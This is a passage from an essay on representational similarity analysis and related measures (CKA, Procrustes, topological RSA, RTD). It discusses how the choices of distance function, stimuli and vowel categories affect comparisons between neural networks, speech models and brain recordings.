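They trained five networks on each encoding, each with three hidden neurons. Networks with the same encoding had correlations above 0.87. Networks with different encodings had correlations above 0.8, except for somewhat lower values in comparisons involving the sequential encoding. The agreement between the real and Gaussian networks is unsurprising, because the distances between samples in those two encodings were already almost perfectly correlated. The binary encoding is a better test, since its distances correlated at only about 0.6 with those in the real and Gaussian encodings.

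In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden neurons from one to ten. Networks with one or two failed to learn the task. Among the rest, distances in the hidden layer had an average correlation of 0.93 across networks of different sizes that used the same encoding. These distances correlated only weakly with distances between the encoded samples, so the networks had not simply copied their inputs. But the correlation between networks trained on the real and sequential encodings was only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attributed to shorter training. Networks can therefore learn the same five labels and still arrange the samples quite differently.

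The labels may also explain part of the agreement. A network that sorts samples into five groups tends to put members of the same group close together and different groups far apart. If two networks gathered each group at a single point and kept the points equally far apart, their distances would agree perfectly, even if the networks used different properties of the light to sort the samples.

In *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, Fodor and Lepore (1999) rejected Churchland's use of this work as an answer to them. The dimensions of a neural space are neurons, but those of a semantic space are properties, such as hardness or weight, that a concept can represent something as having. They denied that Laakso and Cottrell's method could identify similar brain states in creatures with different numbers of neurons, because the same activity may have a different function in a larger brain. Even if it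 could, they argued, similar brain states need not have similar contents.

Their example concerns two people who agree about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are. One of them also thinks that rocks are animate and abstract, properties that the other's space does not include. Both people place rocks at the same point on the three shared dimensions, but their concepts of a rock seem very different. This is a problem for Churchland's suggestion that we compare a smaller space with the matching part of a larger one. It is less of a problem for Laakso and Cottrell's method, which uses every neuron in both networks. If the extra beliefs affect the activations, they will usually also change how far rocks are from turtles or numbers.

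Fodor and Lepore's general distinction still holds despite this reply. In one defence of Churchland's programme, which keeps the distinction, clusters of points carry meaning rather than single neurons. Networks of different sizes can then have the same carriers, but what a cluster means depends on which property of the inputs explains how the network uses that cluster. Distances help identify the carriers but don't settle what they mean.

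Newman's objection does not apply here in its original form, because each point is labeled with the input that produced it. But the label does not show which property of the input the network responded to, and most of the later objections concern this missing information.

### Which differences in activity count

Neuroscientists faced the same problem of unmatched dimensions. Functional MRI measures blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels, electrodes can record single neurons, and a network has artificial units. Nobody knows which voxels, neurons and units correspond to one another, so in 2008 Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues compared tables of the dissimilarities between responses instead. The tables for humans and macaques matched closely in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. In both species, the difference between responses to animate and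 inanimate things was larger than the difference between responses to faces and bodies.

Kriegeskorte and others then extended the comparison to deep networks that had learned to label photographs. They found that early layers were most similar to early stages of visual processing in the brain, and later layers to later stages. Nobody had trained these networks to imitate a brain, so some researchers concluded that the demands of recognising objects produce similar representations in both.

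Such comparisons require a distance function, and choosing one involves an assumption about which differences in activity matter. Euclidean distance, for example, is affected by differences in the overall strength of the response, whereas correlation distance is not. Kieval (2022), in *Mapping representational mechanisms with deep neural networks*, notes that researchers commonly choose correlation distance because it is unaffected by scale, but considers it an open question whether this is a good reason.

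Noise-weighted distances make a different assumption. A brain's response to the same picture varies from one presentation to the next, and a difference between two responses is harder to detect if it lies in a direction where they vary a great deal. If Σ is the covariance matrix of this noise, the squared Mahalanobis distance between responses *x* and *y* is

(*x* − *y*) Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *y*)ᵀ

In the tall rectangle, adjacent conditions are 2 apart horizontally and 3 apart vertically. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in the horizontal neuron and 3 in the vertical neuron, the noise-weighted distances are 2 and 1. The tall rectangle then has the same distances as the wide one.

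The noise also affects which transformations leave the distance unchanged. If an invertible linear transformation *A* acts on both the responses and their noise, Σ becomes *A*ᵀΣ*A*, and *A* cancels out of the formula. Tripling a neuron's response along with its noise therefore doesn't change the distance, but tripling the response alone does. This gives a physical reason to ignore some uneven stretches and count others. The reason doesn't carry over easily to artificial networks, because most of them give the same activations every time they receive the same input. An experimenter who wants a noise-weighted distance for such a network has to decide what the noise should be.

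The choice of distance measure can change a scientific conclusion. Fernando Ramírez and colleagues (2014) recorded responses to faces at five angles, from one profile to the other, in a region of the human brain that responds strongly to faces. They asked whether neurons there each prefer a single view or respond equally to mirror-image views, such as left and right profiles. The data favoured single views when compared by correlation distance, but did not separate the two hypotheses when compared by Euclidean distance. A researcher who used only Euclidean distance would therefore have missed the evidence for single views, though relying on that evidence requires assuming that the overall strength of the responses is irrelevant.

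Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues (2020) tried to choose between distance functions empirically, preferring those that best predicted which conditions a classifier would confuse. The best functions were the same across brain regions but differed between tasks, and correlation distance consistently did worse than the alternatives. Kieval warns that this approach assumes the brain uses whatever a classifier can decode from its activity.

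### From matching distances to a shared mechanism

The philosopher Bojana Grujičić, writing in *Synthese* in 2024, argued that this disagreement undermines the use of RSA to show that deep networks explain object recognition. The argument is about mechanistic explanation, which describes the parts and activities responsible for something and how they are organised. Its steps are as follows:

1. A network explains how the brain recognises objects only if its parts correspond to the parts of the brain's mechanism that are relevant to recognising objects.
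2. The relevant parts are vehicles of representation, meaning types of neural activity that carry information about the stimulus and affect later processing.
3. Different distance functions pick out different vehicles, and so match different types of mechanism in the network and the brain.
4. Neither RSA nor the way researchers use it establishes which of these is relevant to recognising objects.
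5. A match found with RSA therefore doesn't show that the network has the brain's mechanism.

Grujičić supports the third step on two views of what the vehicles are. On the first, they are the tuning functions of single neurons, which describe how a neuron's response depends on some feature of the stimulus. Many sets of tuning functions produce the same distances, and a table of correlation distances is compatible with different sets than a table of Euclidean distances. On the second, they are neural manifolds, the surfaces formed by a population's responses to many views of an object. Correlation distance defines a manifold's shape without the overall strength of the response, which Euclidean distance includes.

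The third step is the weakest. A distance function describes activity without changing it, and a network could match a brain in both the pattern and the strength of its responses. The two descriptions imply rival mechanisms only if later processing uses only one of these properties. So the argument depends on the fourth step, which is a claim about missing evidence.

For an artificial network, we can often obtain that evidence from the weights. If we add the same amount *c* to every activation in a layer, the input to a neuron in the next layer changes by *c* times the sum of that neuron's weights, so it stays the same only if those weights sum to zero. If we instead multiply every activation by a positive number, and the remaining layers use ReLUs and add no constants, every later activation is multiplied by the same number and the network chooses the same label. Neither change affects correlation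 distance, but adding *c* may change the label. We have no comparable access to a brain's weights.

Grujičić suggests testing whether networks that are similar on a given measure make similar errors on unusual images such as silhouettes, but thinks the best test is to intervene on the neural activity. Ding and colleagues and the ReSi benchmark provide evidence much like that from the first test for networks, though no single measure was always best. The fourth step therefore describes a lack of evidence rather than a flaw in distances themselves.

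Grujičić also concludes that these networks don't even offer a possible explanation. A useful possible explanation narrows down what to look for, as when Thomas Schelling showed that neighbourhoods can become segregated merely because people prefer not to be in the minority. Grujičić argues that the same deep network suggests opposite answers about whether response strength matters, depending on the distance function. The conclusion seems too strong, because a network's weights can determine whether response strength matters in that network. The resulting hypothesis about the brain might be wrong, but it would be definite enough to test.

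### Different features with the same distances

Two systems can have matching distances even if they respond to different properties of the stimuli. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) constructed several examples in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. In the simplest, each object is a point in a plane. Similarities in one system depend on the distance between the points, and similarities in the other depend on the angle between them as seen from the origin. For a set of birds and bicycles, objects that were far apart also differed in angle, so the two systems had highly correlated geometries. For dogs and aeroplanes, distance and angle were unrelated, and the correlation was low.

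Dujmović and colleagues call the first result a mimic effect, because one system's geometry imitates the other's, and the second a modulation effect, because the score depends on the stimuli.

They then produced both effects in image classifiers. They trained one network on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and three others on copies in which the position of a single added pixel revealed the category. These three were almost perfect when the pixel was present and close to chance when it was missing, so they had learned little about the objects.

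For one of the three networks, the experimenters placed the ten pixels so that categories far apart in the ordinary network also had pixels far apart in the image. On photographs with the added pixel, the RSA score between this network and the ordinary one was almost as high as between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower for the other two networks, one with pixel positions unrelated to the ordinary network's distances and one with positions that reversed them. On photographs without the pixel, all three networks had low scores.

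The same method worked with recordings from macaques. A network that relied entirely on a small added patch matched the inferior temporal cortex as closely as a network trained on natural photographs did. The experimenters had chosen the patch positions using the macaque distances, so this shows only that such a match is possible. Their last study is more worrying, because they placed the pixels using only the hierarchy of categories, with faces near bodies and animate things far from inanimate ones. The network still matched human recordings as closely as an ordinary network did, whereas random positions gave a significantly lower score. Colour, texture and shape may all follow a similar hierarchy in photographs, so a network could match the brain while using a different property from the one the brain uses.

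Grujičić points to a possible real case. People recognise objects mainly by shape, while many image classifiers rely heavily on texture. Yet the geometries of some of those classifiers match that of the human inferior temporal cortex about as well as other networks' geometries do. Dujmović and colleagues don't claim to have shown that such confounds explain published results, and they say their findings are "not an indictment of RSA per se".

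The geometries really do match on the photographs with the well-placed pixel, so a different measure of the same distances would not help much. The mistake is to infer from the match that the systems use the same features. We can expose this mistake by removing the pixel from a photograph, which should change the representation greatly in the network that depends on the pixel and hardly at all in the ordinary network. If two systems had the same distances across a set of stimuli that included the same photographs with and without the pixel, one could not depend on the pixel while the other ignored it.

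The modulation effect does require a realist who refers to "the distances in this layer" to specify which inputs they are distances between. A match on a thousand photographs supports a claim about those photographs, and extending that claim to other photographs needs the same kind of evidence as any other generalisation.

Laakso and Cottrell's view is close to the claim that the geometry is the representation, so that systems with the same distances represent the world alike by definition. On that claim, the mimic effect is no longer an objection. But then we can't infer from a representational match whether a system recognises objects by their shape or by a stray pixel, which is often what neuroscientists wanted to know.

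### The same distances with neurons organised differently

*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2026) makes a related criticism. RSA and CKA treat stimuli as points and neurons as dimensions. One can instead treat each neuron as a point, located by its responses to the stimuli. The resulting cloud, which the paper calls an encoding manifold, shows whether the neurons fall into distinct types or vary continuously. In the mouse retina they fall into the known types of output cell, while in the primary visual cortex they vary continuously.

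To test whether standard measures detect this organisation, they trained 40 small networks to recognise handwritten digits. Twenty learned normally. For the other twenty, an added penalty pushed hidden neurons that responded most strongly to the same digit towards similar responses, so that the neurons formed clusters. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. The first four rows of the table show how similar networks of each kind are to normally trained ones.

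| Measure | Normal training | Clustered neurons |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes *R*² | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity of encoding manifolds | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% |
| Overlap between the neurons that contribute to different digits | 0.463 | 0.407 |
| Tendency of neurons that prefer the same digit to be connected | 0.277 | 0.501 |

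The differences are statistically significant only in the last four of the seven rows. The last row is for the second convolutional layer, and the row above it is for the fully connected layer.

Bertram and colleagues found a similar pattern in recordings from mice. When they selected the most informative neurons, about 5% of a population brought most measures close to their maximum. Samples of neurons from a few local clusters scored about as well as samples spread across the whole encoding manifold. The exception was the accuracy of a classifier that labels each stimulus by its nearest neighbours. For visual cortex responses to moving striped patterns, this accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.20 when the sample was clustered. The overall correlation between distances can therefore stay high even when a stimulus's nearest neighbours no longer reliably predict its label.

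Much of the digit result follows from the choice of invariance group. A high Procrustes *R*² means a rotation can turn most of one layer's representation into the other's, and rotations can reorganise neurons without changing any distance between stimuli. In the centred wide rectangle, for example, the two neurons are uncorrelated, but a 45° rotation gives them a correlation of (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6. Lin and Kriegeskorte describe the table of dissimilarities as a summary that abstracts from the roles of individual neurons, so anyone who adopts it has already decided to leave these roles out.

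The difference on blurred digits is more troubling. If two layers differed only by a rotation on every input, and the next layer's weights compensated for it, the two networks would give the same output for blurred digits too. So either their distances differ on blurred digits, or the rest of the network uses the layer differently. Comparing distances on blurred digits could help show which is true. The difference is also small, under four percentage points, and the penalty may have affected the networks in ways other than clustering their neurons.

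This criticism counts against distances between stimuli as a complete description of a layer. They may still be the right description for someone who wants to know what later processing could read from the layer. The criticism also doesn't count against relational structure in general. Bertram and colleagues compare encoding manifolds with the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which matches two clouds of points so that the distances within one agree as closely as possible with the distances within the other. Their remedy is therefore a second table of distances, this time between neurons. They recommend using it alongside the usual measures and don't claim that it identifies the circuits that cause a network's behaviour.

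### Is the shared geometry a real pattern?

Kieval defends RSA as an idealisation, a deliberate simplification that leaves out detail to bring out a pattern. On this account, RSA links the parts of a network to the parts of a brain indirectly, through a causal pattern that both share, rather than matching them directly. The simplifications depend on what the researcher wants to explain, but the pattern can be real.

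This answers the complaint that RSA leaves out differences in architecture and in single neurons, because every model leaves something out. It is a weaker answer to the mimic effect. Two systems may have the same geometry because they share a causal pattern, or because two different properties happen to vary together in the chosen photographs, and a high RSA score doesn't distinguish these cases.

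Kieval recognises the danger of choosing simplifications that favour a preferred result, with an example from work on the inferior temporal cortex. When researchers included only the voxels that responded most strongly to the pictures, the distances showed clear groups of faces and bodies. When they included 10,000 voxels, the groups almost disappeared. Kieval thinks there are good theoretical reasons to believe in the groups, and therefore to treat leaving out the weaker voxels as removing noise. But those reasons have to come from outside the RSA score, because the score depends on which voxels researchers keep.

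Mamak and Miłkowski propose that structural similarity must be combined with other kinds of correspondence. The networks that relied on a pixel show how this could help. The distances between their representations matched those of an ordinary network, but their responses did not depend on the shapes of the objects. One could discover this by changing the shapes and leaving the pixel alone. On this proposal, distances are part of the evidence for what a system represents but do not settle it by themselves.

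Marco Facchin objects more radically that neuroscientists have not observed any structure of the required kind, one that works like a map, with parts related in the same way as the parts of what it represents. RSA between a brain and a network could not reveal such a structure, even with a perfect score, because it compares their responses with each other and not with the world. To find a map of colours, for instance, we would have to show that distances between responses correspond to relations between the colours themselves, and that the brain or network uses this correspondence.

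Facchin's objection is therefore to the claim that internal structure represents something by resembling it. Someone can believe in the distances between a layer's activations without making that claim, because the distances exist and can be measured whether or not the layer represents anything that way.

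## Vowels in speech models: the choice of what is related to what

Facchin argued that to find a map inside a brain or a network, we would need to know how the things it represents are related. For vowels, phoneticians have measured these relations since the 1950s. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, used such measurements to test similarity measures on networks that process speech. They also varied the set of conditions between which distances are measured, a set that Kornblith and colleagues and Ding and colleagues had held fixed.

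### Distances between vowels

The resonances of the vocal tract, called formants, strengthen some frequencies in the voice. The first formant is high when the tongue is low, as in "father", and the second is high when the tongue is far forward, as in "see". Plotting one against the other gives each vowel a position in a plane, so we can measure distances between vowels as well as label them. The vowel of "see", for example, is closer to that of "sit" than to that of "father". Standard signal processing extracts both formants from a recording without using any of the networks under test. Earlier work, including *Phone and speaker spatial organization in self-supervised speech representations* (2023), used linear CKA to compare speech models with formants.

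Khaous and Wisniewski converted the frequencies to a scale that reflects how people hear them, then gave both formants the same spread within each language. Rescaling one formant relative to the other stretches the space unevenly and changes which vowels are close, so even the external reference involves a choice of structure. They list the reference's units among the choices they did not test.

They used recordings of people reading aloud in fifteen languages, which have from five vowel categories (Spanish) to 28 (English). They averaged a network's activations over the duration of each recorded vowel, then across all recordings of the same category, so each condition is a category such as the vowel of "see". They then used RSA to compare the distances between categories in the network with those in the formant plane.

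The 27 representations included nine controls from speech networks with random weights and two from an image model that received pictures of the sound's spectrum. The table gives the median score over the fifteen languages.

| Representation | RSA score against the formant plane |
|---|---|
| Eight pretrained speech and audio models | 0.90 |
| Three sets of spectral features, computed without learning | 0.85 |
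| Four networks that compress audio | 0.84 |
| The first four formants, used as a representation | 0.76 |
| Nine untrained networks | 0.50 |
| One image model, run at two frame rates | 0.33 |

An untrained network already scores 0.50 in these controls, so a score of 0.85 is less impressive than it sounds. Pretrained models beat spectral features by about 0.047, or 9% of the distance from the untrained networks to a perfect score. Even this margin may overstate their advantage, because Khaous and Wisniewski reported each network at its best layer, while the spectral features have only one layer. They estimate that this accounts for 46% of the margin.

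### Agreement between measures

RSA, linear CKA and Procrustes rank the 27 representations almost alike, with correlations between their rankings of 0.94 to 0.97. Much of this agreement comes from ranking trained networks above untrained ones, which is easy. Excluding the untrained networks and the image model leaves sixteen representations, for which the correlations fall to between 0.78 and 0.91. In English alone, the correlation between the RSA and Procrustes rankings is only 0.64.

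The pretrained models do better than the spectral features on all three measures. Their advantage is 9.4% of the gap between the untrained networks' score and a perfect score under RSA, 8.7% under CKA and 6.7% under Procrustes. The disagreements between measures that Ding and colleagues found therefore don't affect the broad conclusion here, though they could affect a choice between two good speech models.

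### Which vowels, and how many

To study the choice of conditions, Khaous and Wisniewski compared HuBERT-large, a model trained on unlabelled speech, with a standard set of 40 spectral coefficients. They drew 500 random selections of English vowels for each of five selection sizes and calculated how far HuBERT's score exceeded that of the coefficients.

| Number of vowels | Average gap | Standard deviation across selections |
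|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.144 |
| 7 | 0.054 | 0.082 |
| 12 | 0.059 | 0.047 |
| 15 | 0.058 | 0.037 |
| 20 | 0.058 | 0.023 |
| 28 | 0.059 | Only one selection is possible |

The number of vowels has no measurable effect on the average gap, but when there are few vowels, the gap depends heavily on which ones are chosen. Two researchers who each picked five vowels would report gaps that differed by 0.146 on average, while the effect they were trying to measure is 0.0545. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, about a third of five-vowel selections would put the spectral coefficients ahead of HuBERT.

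The choice matters less as selections of vowels grow, since the standard deviation falls. This is partly because larger selections overlap more; two random sets of twenty share about fourteen vowels on average. Small selections also give RSA few distances to compare. Five vowels have only ten between them, so the rank correlation can change only in steps of about 0.012.

Because random selections might include sets that no researcher would use, Khaous and Wisniewski kept only selections whose vowels were about as spread out as the vowels of real languages. For selections of five vowels, this reduced the standard deviation by about a fifth, to 0.113, which is still twice the effect. Four summaries of how a selection covers the plane explained only a tenth of the variation in the gap, so a researcher can't replace the list of vowels with a description of its spread.

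They argue that the external reference lets them show that a conclusion is wrong, whereas earlier work could show only that it changed. But the formant plane supplies correct distances for every selection of vowels, so a result that favours the spectral coefficients on five vowels may be right about those five, even though it is wrong about English vowels in general.

Researchers must also decide how finely to divide the vowels. Phoneticians disagree about whether a long and a short vowel are two categories, and whether a diphthong, which glides from one vowel to another, is one category or two. The software that located the vowels distinguishes 28 in English. Grouping them by the sets of words they occur in, a standard way to compare English accents, gives twelve. Using the twelve groups raised the scores of the six weakest representations by 0.12 on average and those of the six strongest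 by only 0.03. It also reduced a strong speech model's advantage over its untrained counterparts from 0.317 to 0.224.

A third decision is which recordings to include. Researchers often discard very short vowels because their formants are hard to measure. In Polish, the only language where the spectral features led, raising the minimum duration from zero to 100 milliseconds changed the gap from −0.047 to −0.002. Khaous and Wisniewski had predicted that the effect on the comparison would be largest in Russian, which has many short, reduced vowels. Russian did lose the most recordings, but the effect there was only the fourth largest among the fifteen languages.

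### Rankings of models and rankings of languages

The ranking of the models was more stable than the size of the gaps between them. Rankings at the shortest and longest duration thresholds correlated at 0.92, and rankings from two distance functions at 0.93. Rankings from two random selections of fourteen English vowels also correlated at 0.93. With only five vowels in each selection, the correlation fell to 0.54, or 0.31 without the untrained networks and the image model. Spanish has only five vowels, and in this dataset Mandarin has seven and Polish eight.

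Rankings of the languages by how far a speech model beat the spectral features were much less stable. They had a correlation of 0.51 between the two thresholds and 0.52 between the two distance functions. With only fifteen languages, these correlations are uncertain, and the 95% interval for the first runs from −0.07 to 0.88. The study therefore gives no basis for saying that a model represents vowels better in one language than in another, although it doesn't rule out a stable ranking.

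The paper's subtitle, *What You Compare Beats How You Compare It*, is stronger than some of its results support. Scores for the middle half of selections of fourteen vowels span 10.7% of the distance from the untrained networks to a perfect score, compared with 7.2% for changing the distance function. The standard deviation across the same selections is 8.7% of that distance, about the same as the 8.6% for changing the duration threshold. Switching from RSA to Procrustes also changes the ranking of the sixteen representations in English more than switching between two sets of fourteen vowels does.

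Khaous and Wisniewski claim effects of this size only for vowel geometry. The results on selecting and merging vowels come from English alone, because no other language in the sample has enough vowels for so many selections. Outside speech, they tested only the effect of choosing the best layer, and they also found it with computer-generated images of simple shapes.

### Invariance acts on a table that already exists

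These limits don't affect a more general point about invariance groups. Let *X* be a table with one row per recorded vowel. Averaging the recordings in each category multiplies *X* on the left by a table *M*, whose entries give the weight of each recording in each category. A transformation of the neurons multiplies *X* on the right. The two operations don't interfere, because

*M*(*XQ*) = (*MX*)*Q*

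for every *M* and every *Q*. Any group of linear transformations of the neurons is therefore compatible with any way of selecting and grouping the inputs. Deciding that rotations make no difference doesn't tell us whether English has 28 vowels or twelve.

The wide and tall rectangles show how much the Procrustes distance can depend on *M*, even when the activations and the invariance group stay the same. If we average A with C and B with D, each layer has two conditions, left and right, that lie 2 apart, so the Procrustes distance between the layers is 0 and the stretch disappears. If we instead average A with B and C with D, the two conditions lie 1 apart in the first layer and 3 apart in the second, and the Procrustes distance is √2.

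Newman also takes the collection of related things as given in his objection, and Votsis explains that Russell, too, used "structure" to mean one or more relations over a single domain. We can name the relation for a network, but we still have to say what the domain's members are.

Frigg (2006) raises this problem for physical objects in *Scientific Representation and the Semantic View of Theories*. The four hydrogen atoms of a methane molecule form a tetrahedron. If we take its corners as the objects and relate those joined by an edge, the structure has four objects, and all six pairs are related. If we take the edges as the objects and relate those that meet at a corner, the structure has six objects and twelve related pairs. Frigg concludes that the molecule has a structure only relative to a description. He distinguishes this from Newman's result because both structures reflect real features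 of the molecule.

The two descriptions of methane contain the same information, since we can reconstruct either from the other, but this isn't true of the two inventories of English vowels. Given the Gram matrix for single recordings, *XX*ᵀ, we can calculate the Gram matrix for any grouping as *MXX*ᵀ*M*ᵀ, but we can't recover 28 categories from twelve. This suggests that a realist should start from single inputs and treat categories as summaries.

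### Representations as functions on all inputs

On this view, a network's representation is the function that maps every possible input to a pattern of activations, and any table of activations is a sample from that function. Researchers no longer have to group the inputs. Khaous and Wisniewski predicted that the choice of vowels would hardly matter if each recording had its own row, and their results confirmed the main part of that prediction.

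Nobody can test every input, but Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, show that a sample can be enough. They study a distance closely related to linear CKA. Let *k*(*u*, *u*′) be the inner product of one network's responses to inputs *u* and *u*′, averaged over neurons and centred, and let *h*(*u*, *u*′) be the same for the other network. The squared distance is the average of

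(*k*(*u*, *u*′) − *h*(*u*, *u*′))²

over random pairs of inputs. They prove a limit on the estimation error that shrinks as the numbers of inputs and neurons grow. The rate doesn't depend on how many dimensions the inputs have, so comparing two networks on natural images need not take an impossibly large sample.

However, drawing random pairs requires a probability distribution over inputs. If that distribution covers every input, it doesn't affect whether two representations match exactly, but it does affect how similar they are when they match only in part. For example, linear CKA between the two rectangles is 0.62 when all four conditions are equally likely. If the bottom corners, A and B, occur nine times as often as the top ones, CKA rises to 0.83, because the layers then vary less in the direction where they differ.

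Comparisons of real models show similar effects. Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, selected images on which several vision models agreed. Under the same measure, the similarity between vision and language models was up to twice as high on these images as on others. Ciernik and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, compared 64 vision models on 23 datasets and found that similarities between models varied with the dataset. The relative similarities of models trained without labels were the most consistent across datasets.

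A realist who takes this approach must therefore weight the inputs as well as choose them. Weighting all possible sound waves equally would be a poor choice for a speech model, since nearly all of them are noise. Natural speech is a better choice, but the realist must still decide which languages and speakers to include, and in what proportions.

### Categories that the network distinguishes

The other reply is to take the conditions from the network. If its activations fall into clusters, we can treat each cluster as one condition, without asking phoneticians how many vowels there are. Speech researchers already form such clusters, which they call discrete units. *An Empirical Analysis of Discrete Unit Representations in Speech Language Modeling Pre-training* (2025) reports that units tend to specialise in particular phonemes, the sounds that distinguish words in a language.

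This reply works only if there is a non-arbitrary number of clusters, and present methods don't provide one. In the same study, the correspondence with phonemes became finer-grained when the researchers asked for more clusters. Poli, Khentout and colleagues (2026) introduce *DiscoPhon*, a benchmark for discovering a language's phonemes from unlabelled speech, and describe their choice of 256 units as arbitrary. They fix the number because systems could otherwise improve their scores just by using more units. They also chose which layer to use by testing how well it separated known speech sounds, so that choice depended on linguists' categories.

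When Poli and colleagues let several units stand for one phoneme, the best system's error rate on the test languages was 62%. When they gave systems the correct number of phonemes and required one unit for each, every error rate was above 100%, which is possible because inserted sounds count as errors. A network's categories could still be real without matching phonemes, but we could not then use them to learn how the network arranges vowels.

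Clustering also brings back the choice of invariance group, because most methods group points that are close together. With two clusters, the wide rectangle divides into left and right, and the tall one into bottom and top. The two layers then share no conditions, so we can't compare distances between conditions across the layers. We could put inputs in the same condition only if both layers group them together, which here gives back the four original corners. But the conditions would then depend on which networks we compare, and each added network could divide them further. With enough networks, every input might become its own condition, and we would again have to decide which inputs to include.

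## Keeping only the topology

After choosing the inputs, a researcher still has to decide how much of the distances between their representations to believe in. One proposal keeps only which inputs are close together or connected, and ignores how far apart the rest are. Lin and Kriegeskorte developed a version of RSA that does this, and gave two reasons for it. If a brain can already tell two inputs apart perfectly, moving its responses to them further apart makes no difference, so variation among large distances may be peculiar to one individual. Variation among very small distances may just be measurement noise. Both reasons assume noisy responses, so they are weaker for most artificial networks.

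### From distances to a neighbourhood graph

Topological RSA starts from the usual table of distances. Lin and Kriegeskorte replaced each distance with its rank, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and chose a lower threshold *l* and an upper threshold *u*. The transform then changes each ranked distance *d* as follows:

- If *d* is at most *l*, it becomes 0.
- If *d* lies between *l* and *u*, it becomes (*d* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*).
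- If *d* is at least *u*, it becomes 1.

The table applies three settings to the same five distances.

| Ranked distance | *l* = 0, *u* = 1 | *l* = 0.40, *u* = 0.65 | *l* = 0.50, *u* = 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |

The first setting changes nothing, so it gives ordinary RSA on ranks. The middle setting removes the difference between 0.10 and 0.30 but quadruples the difference between 0.45 and 0.60. The last leaves little more than a neighbourhood graph, in which two conditions are either neighbours or not.

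A second version links only conditions closer than *u* and measures the distance between each pair as the length of the shortest path through the graph. Lin and Kriegeskorte illustrated this with 40 stimuli whose responses lie along a figure of eight. In some figures the curve crosses itself in the middle, and in others one strand passes just clear of the other. They also bent some of the figures. Ordinary distances grouped the figures by whether they were bent, while path lengths grouped them by whether the curve crossed itself, because a crossing shortens the path between many pairs of stimuli.

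### Identifying brain regions and layers

Lin and Kriegeskorte tested the method on brain scans of 24 people who had looked at 62 pictures of faces, objects and places. A good summary should ignore differences between individuals but keep differences between regions. To test this, they took a table from one of eight visual regions in one person and guessed which region it came from by comparing it with each region's average table across the other people and choosing the closest.

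The thresholds 0.40 and 0.65 did best, though other settings came close. Summaries near the neighbourhood-graph end did not differ significantly from those near the full-geometry end (*p* = 0.434), but with only 24 people, the test could have missed a small difference. Both kinds of summary did better than those with both thresholds low (*p* ≈ 0.005 in each case), so it isn't enough to know which pictures are very close together.

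They ran the same test on ten copies of a nine-layer image classifier trained from different seeds, adding increasing amounts of noise to the distances. The topological and geometric summaries identified layers about equally well at low noise, but the geometric summaries did better at noise levels of 0.2 or more. This is the opposite of what we would expect from the argument from noise. A likely reason is that a full table contains more distances that differ between layers, so noise in any one of them matters less.

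Lin and Kriegeskorte concluded that topological RSA only matched ordinary RSA, and they did not recommend replacing one with the other. If about a third of the distances at each end of the range can be compressed without harming identification, the test gives a realist no reason to believe in the exact sizes of those distances. But the geometric summaries also used ranks, so the test didn't compare topology with the distances themselves. It also measured only how well a table could be traced to its region or layer, not what that region or layer does.

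Topology can miss differences in how precisely a brain represents stimuli, as an example from Lin and Kriegeskorte shows. If we show someone striped patterns at every orientation, the responses should form a closed loop. If the brain represents horizontal and vertical stripes more precisely than slanted ones, the responses will be unevenly spaced around that loop, but the topology will still be a circle. Lin and Kriegeskorte also warn that topological summaries can depend more than geometric ones on the choice of stimuli. Removing one picture can lengthen the shortest path between two others without changing the Euclidean distance between them.

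### Comparing when pieces merge

*Representation Topology Divergence* (Barannikov, Trofimov and colleagues, 2022) proposed a measure, RTD, that avoids choosing one threshold. It uses persistent homology, as we did for each rectangle separately, but also keeps track of which condition is which. RTD first divides each layer's distances by their 0.9 quantile, the value that 90% of them do not exceed. It then builds a combined table from the smaller of the two layers' distances for each pair of conditions. At any threshold, the combined table joins two conditions if either layer does. For features such as separate pieces, RTD adds up how much later they merge in one layer than in the combined table, does the same for the other layer, and averages the two totals.

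We can work through a simpler version, RTD-lite, which tracks only when pieces merge. After scaling, the wide rectangle has vertical sides of 0.45 and horizontal sides of 0.89. The tall one has vertical sides of 0.83 and horizontal sides of 0.55. The combined table has 0.45 for the vertical sides and 0.55 for the horizontal sides.

| | First merge | Second merge | Third merge | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
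| Combined table | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 | |
| Wide rectangle | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| Tall rectangle | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.49 |

The average is 0.42. Two identical layers would score 0.

In their main synthetic test, Barannikov and colleagues compared a single cluster of points with versions split into as many as twelve clusters. RTD rose each time the number of clusters did, giving a rank correlation of 1.0, whereas CKA's correlation was only 0.23. In a similar test with rings, the correlations were 0.8 for RTD and −0.2 for CKA.

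A short calculation shows how CKA can miss the clusters. Suppose the original cluster has a variance of 1 in both directions of the plane. We divide its points at random into equal groups and shift each group outwards by a distance *r*, in evenly spaced directions. With three or more groups, the shifts add *r*²/2 to the variance in every direction, however many groups there are. Apart from sampling error, linear CKA between the original and the clustered points is therefore

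1 / (1 + *r*²/2)

If *r* is 2, this is a third for both three clusters and twelve. Procrustes similarity doesn't distinguish these cases either. But the distances do contain the number of clusters, because RTD calculates its score from distances alone. The experiment is therefore a reason to doubt how CKA grades partial matches, but not a reason to stop believing in the distances.

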